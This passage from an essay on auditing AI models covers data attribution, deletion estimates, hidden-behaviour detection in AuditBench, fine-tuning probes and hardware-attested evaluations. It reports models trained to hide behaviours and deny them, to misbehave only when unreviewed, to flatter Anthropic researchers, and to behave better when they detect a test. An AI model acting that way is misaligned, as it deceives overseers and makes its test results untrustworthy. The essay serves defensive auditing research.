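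An AUC of 0.865 could help an investigator find harmful examples. Suppose a dataset of a million examples contains 6,000 harmful ones, and the scores of the harmful and harmless examples follow bell curves of equal width. If the investigator sets the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless examples, about 12% of all flagged examples will be harmful, compared with 0.6% of the whole dataset. With an AUC of 0.604, only about 1.5% of flagged examples will be harmful.

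Reddy and colleagues found no such connection when they repeated the test on the same models before the insecure-code training. The AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The method could therefore help trace emergent misalignment, but it would not have predicted it. It also transferred poorly between models in one direction. When the Qwen model processed harmful answers written by the Mistral model, the AUC fell to 0.247, which means the method usually linked those answers more strongly to the secure code than to the insecure code.

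The experiment also does not prove causation. The models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, so familiarity might explain part of the difference. A stronger test would remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model and check whether the misalignment disappears.

### Estimating the effect of a deletion

Gunn's method estimates the result of such a test without retraining, and it doesn't assume that effects add up. Give every record a dial w, where 0 means "train on it as usual" and 1 means "ignore it". Let f be the model's output after training with a given setting of the dials. For the two copies of the guideline,

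f(w₁, w₂) = 0.9 − 0.8·w₁w₂

Turning either dial alone changes nothing, and turning both to 1 gives 0.1. The whole effect comes from the product w₁w₂, which additive methods ignore. Gunn's method also estimates such products, including those of three or more dials.

The difficulty is that a trillion records have about 10²⁴ pairs, far too many to store. Gunn gets around this as follows:

1. Set every dial to its own random multiple of an unknown z.
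2. Run the training calculation with z left in it, so that every weight comes out as a polynomial, such as 3 + 2z − z².
3. Save these polynomials, which combine all the products into a small number of coefficients.
4. Repeat with many different sets of random multiples.

An investigator can later choose any output and any small set of records, and combine the saved results to estimate what the output would have been without those records. The estimate keeps the original random choices fixed, so it applies to the hospital's own model rather than to an average over models trained with different seeds.

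Gunn proves that when d records are deleted, the error is at most ε·α(4√d), except with a small probability δ. The user chooses ε and δ, and α measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the data. The proof assumes what Gunn calls stability, which requires the terms with more dials to shrink quickly.

No one knows whether large language models are stable. Gunn tested microgpt, a tiny language model, after smoothing a few of the calculations used in its training. The terms shrank quickly, as the proof requires. In one test, Gunn estimated how well the model would have predicted the name "max" if its training data had left out the 18 names containing an "x". Estimates that included products of dials were more accurate than the additive estimate.

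Computing power is the other obstacle. The microgpt test used 500 sets of random multiples, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary training run. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formulas in the proof require about 60,000 sets. The vendor might manage a few hundred for a small fine-tuning job, but not for pretraining.

### Deciding what to test

Knowing the data also helps an auditor choose what to test for and under which conditions. If D contains sales scripts from a drug company, the auditor can check whether the model favors that company's products. In the subliminal learning experiments, a student model's preference for wolves could nearly vanish when the system prompt differed from the one used in its training. An auditor with the training data would know which prompt to try.

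In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to find a model's hidden behavior without its training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

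The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped less. Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviors. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

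In one case, models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with them. When a tool made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behavior in 14 of 16 runs on a model that had learned it from example conversations. The tool had recovered a trace of the training data, and an auditor with the attested data could have searched for such users directly.

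But a clue can still be hard to interpret. Some models became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. One tool gave the agent summaries that described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. The researchers in the study by Ye and colleagues had the entire dataset and also struggled to work out how it would affect a model's behavior.

An auditor who suspects a behavior from the data can test for it without a trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tune a small share of a model's parameters on open examples of the suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior should pick it up faster than one learning it from scratch.

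Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and trained a well-behaved counterpart for each. They could not tell the two groups apart with any of ten kinds of prompting attack. When they fine-tuned 5% of the parameters, every misbehaving model showed the trained misbehavior more strongly than its counterpart did.

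The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the original model, even though the examples only resembled the hidden behaviors. It works only if the number of trainable parameters is within a certain range, because a model learns nothing with too few and any model learns the behavior with too many. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Attesting the test result

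If the hospital relies on tests, it needs to know that the reported score belongs to the model it uses. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use secure hardware for this in *Attestable Audits*. The vendor sends encrypted weights to a protected area of a processor, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and code, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the weights, the questions and the code. When a user asks the model a question, the hardware can also sign the answer to show that it came from the tested model.

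In one prototype, an eight-billion-parameter model ran on CPUs with hardware protection. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. The researchers expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five. The user still has to trust the hardware's maker.

Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to fit it into the protected area. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Their protocol allows a vendor to test a compressed copy as an approximation of the full model it deploys. The hospital should not accept this when testing for backdoors, because some backdoors appear only at one level of precision. It should require the tested and deployed weights to have the same hash.

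Secure hardware can also link a test result to the training data. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, trained a small image classifier on such hardware. Training took 514 seconds, and producing the attestation took about 5 milliseconds. A verifier can combine several attestations to confirm that a certain answer came from model M, that M was trained on dataset D, and that M reached a stated accuracy on test set T.

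However, a signed score has the same weaknesses as an unsigned one. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would receive a valid certificate for its good behavior. Keeping the questions secret prevents the vendor from training on them, but the model could still detect that they are test questions.

### When the data has to stay secret

The vendor may have good reasons to hide D, which could contain other hospitals' patient records. A zero-knowledge proof would protect those records while showing that the model was trained on D. But the hospital could not read the hidden data for warning signs, compute gradients on it or search it for clues.

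One option is to run the analysis where the data is and release only the answer. ZkAudit, described earlier, already does this for functions of a committed dataset. Cryptographic proofs would be very slow for the methods in this section, since Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower even for checking a model's ordinary outputs. Secure hardware is more realistic. An AI model could read all of D inside the protected area and output a one-line prediction of side effects.

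This works best for questions with short answers. Choosing one of eight behaviors reveals at most three bits of information about the data. But a list of the records that contributed most to a fault could reveal the records themselves, and the hospital would need to see those records to judge whether the list made sense.

Identifying the supplier, rather than individual records, might be enough. Suppose 40 suppliers contributed to D and the vendor has saved the results of Gunn's method. The hardware could estimate how the faulty recommendation would change without each supplier's data, and report which supplier's data made the most difference without disclosing any record. The estimates would be less reliable for suppliers that contributed many records, because the error bound grows with the number of records deleted.

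More seriously, the hospital couldn't check the analysis. In a multiple-choice test, all three of Ye and colleagues' AI auditors missed the intended behavior for 20% of the collection. A signed verdict of "no side effects expected" would prove that a particular program produced it, but not that it was right. A vendor who could run the program in advance could also keep adjusting the data until it passed. To prevent this, the auditor could keep the program secret, as Schnabl and colleagues allow for test code, and run it only after the vendor has committed to D.

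Investigations also change direction as evidence comes in. The agent in *AuditBench* found the bias toward Anthropic researchers by following up an odd result with new questions. An analysis fixed in advance can't follow up results this way, and every extra question the vendor allows could reveal more about the data. The hardware has limits too. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected computing did not yet work across several GPUs, which would rule out the largest models, and that a single broken device could leak everything inside it.

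The practical solution for a hospital may be to have an independent auditor read D on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can confirm that these are the records the vendor used by hashing them and comparing the result with the commitment in the proof of training. Patients whose records are in D would have to accept one more reader, and the hospital would have to trust the auditor's judgment.
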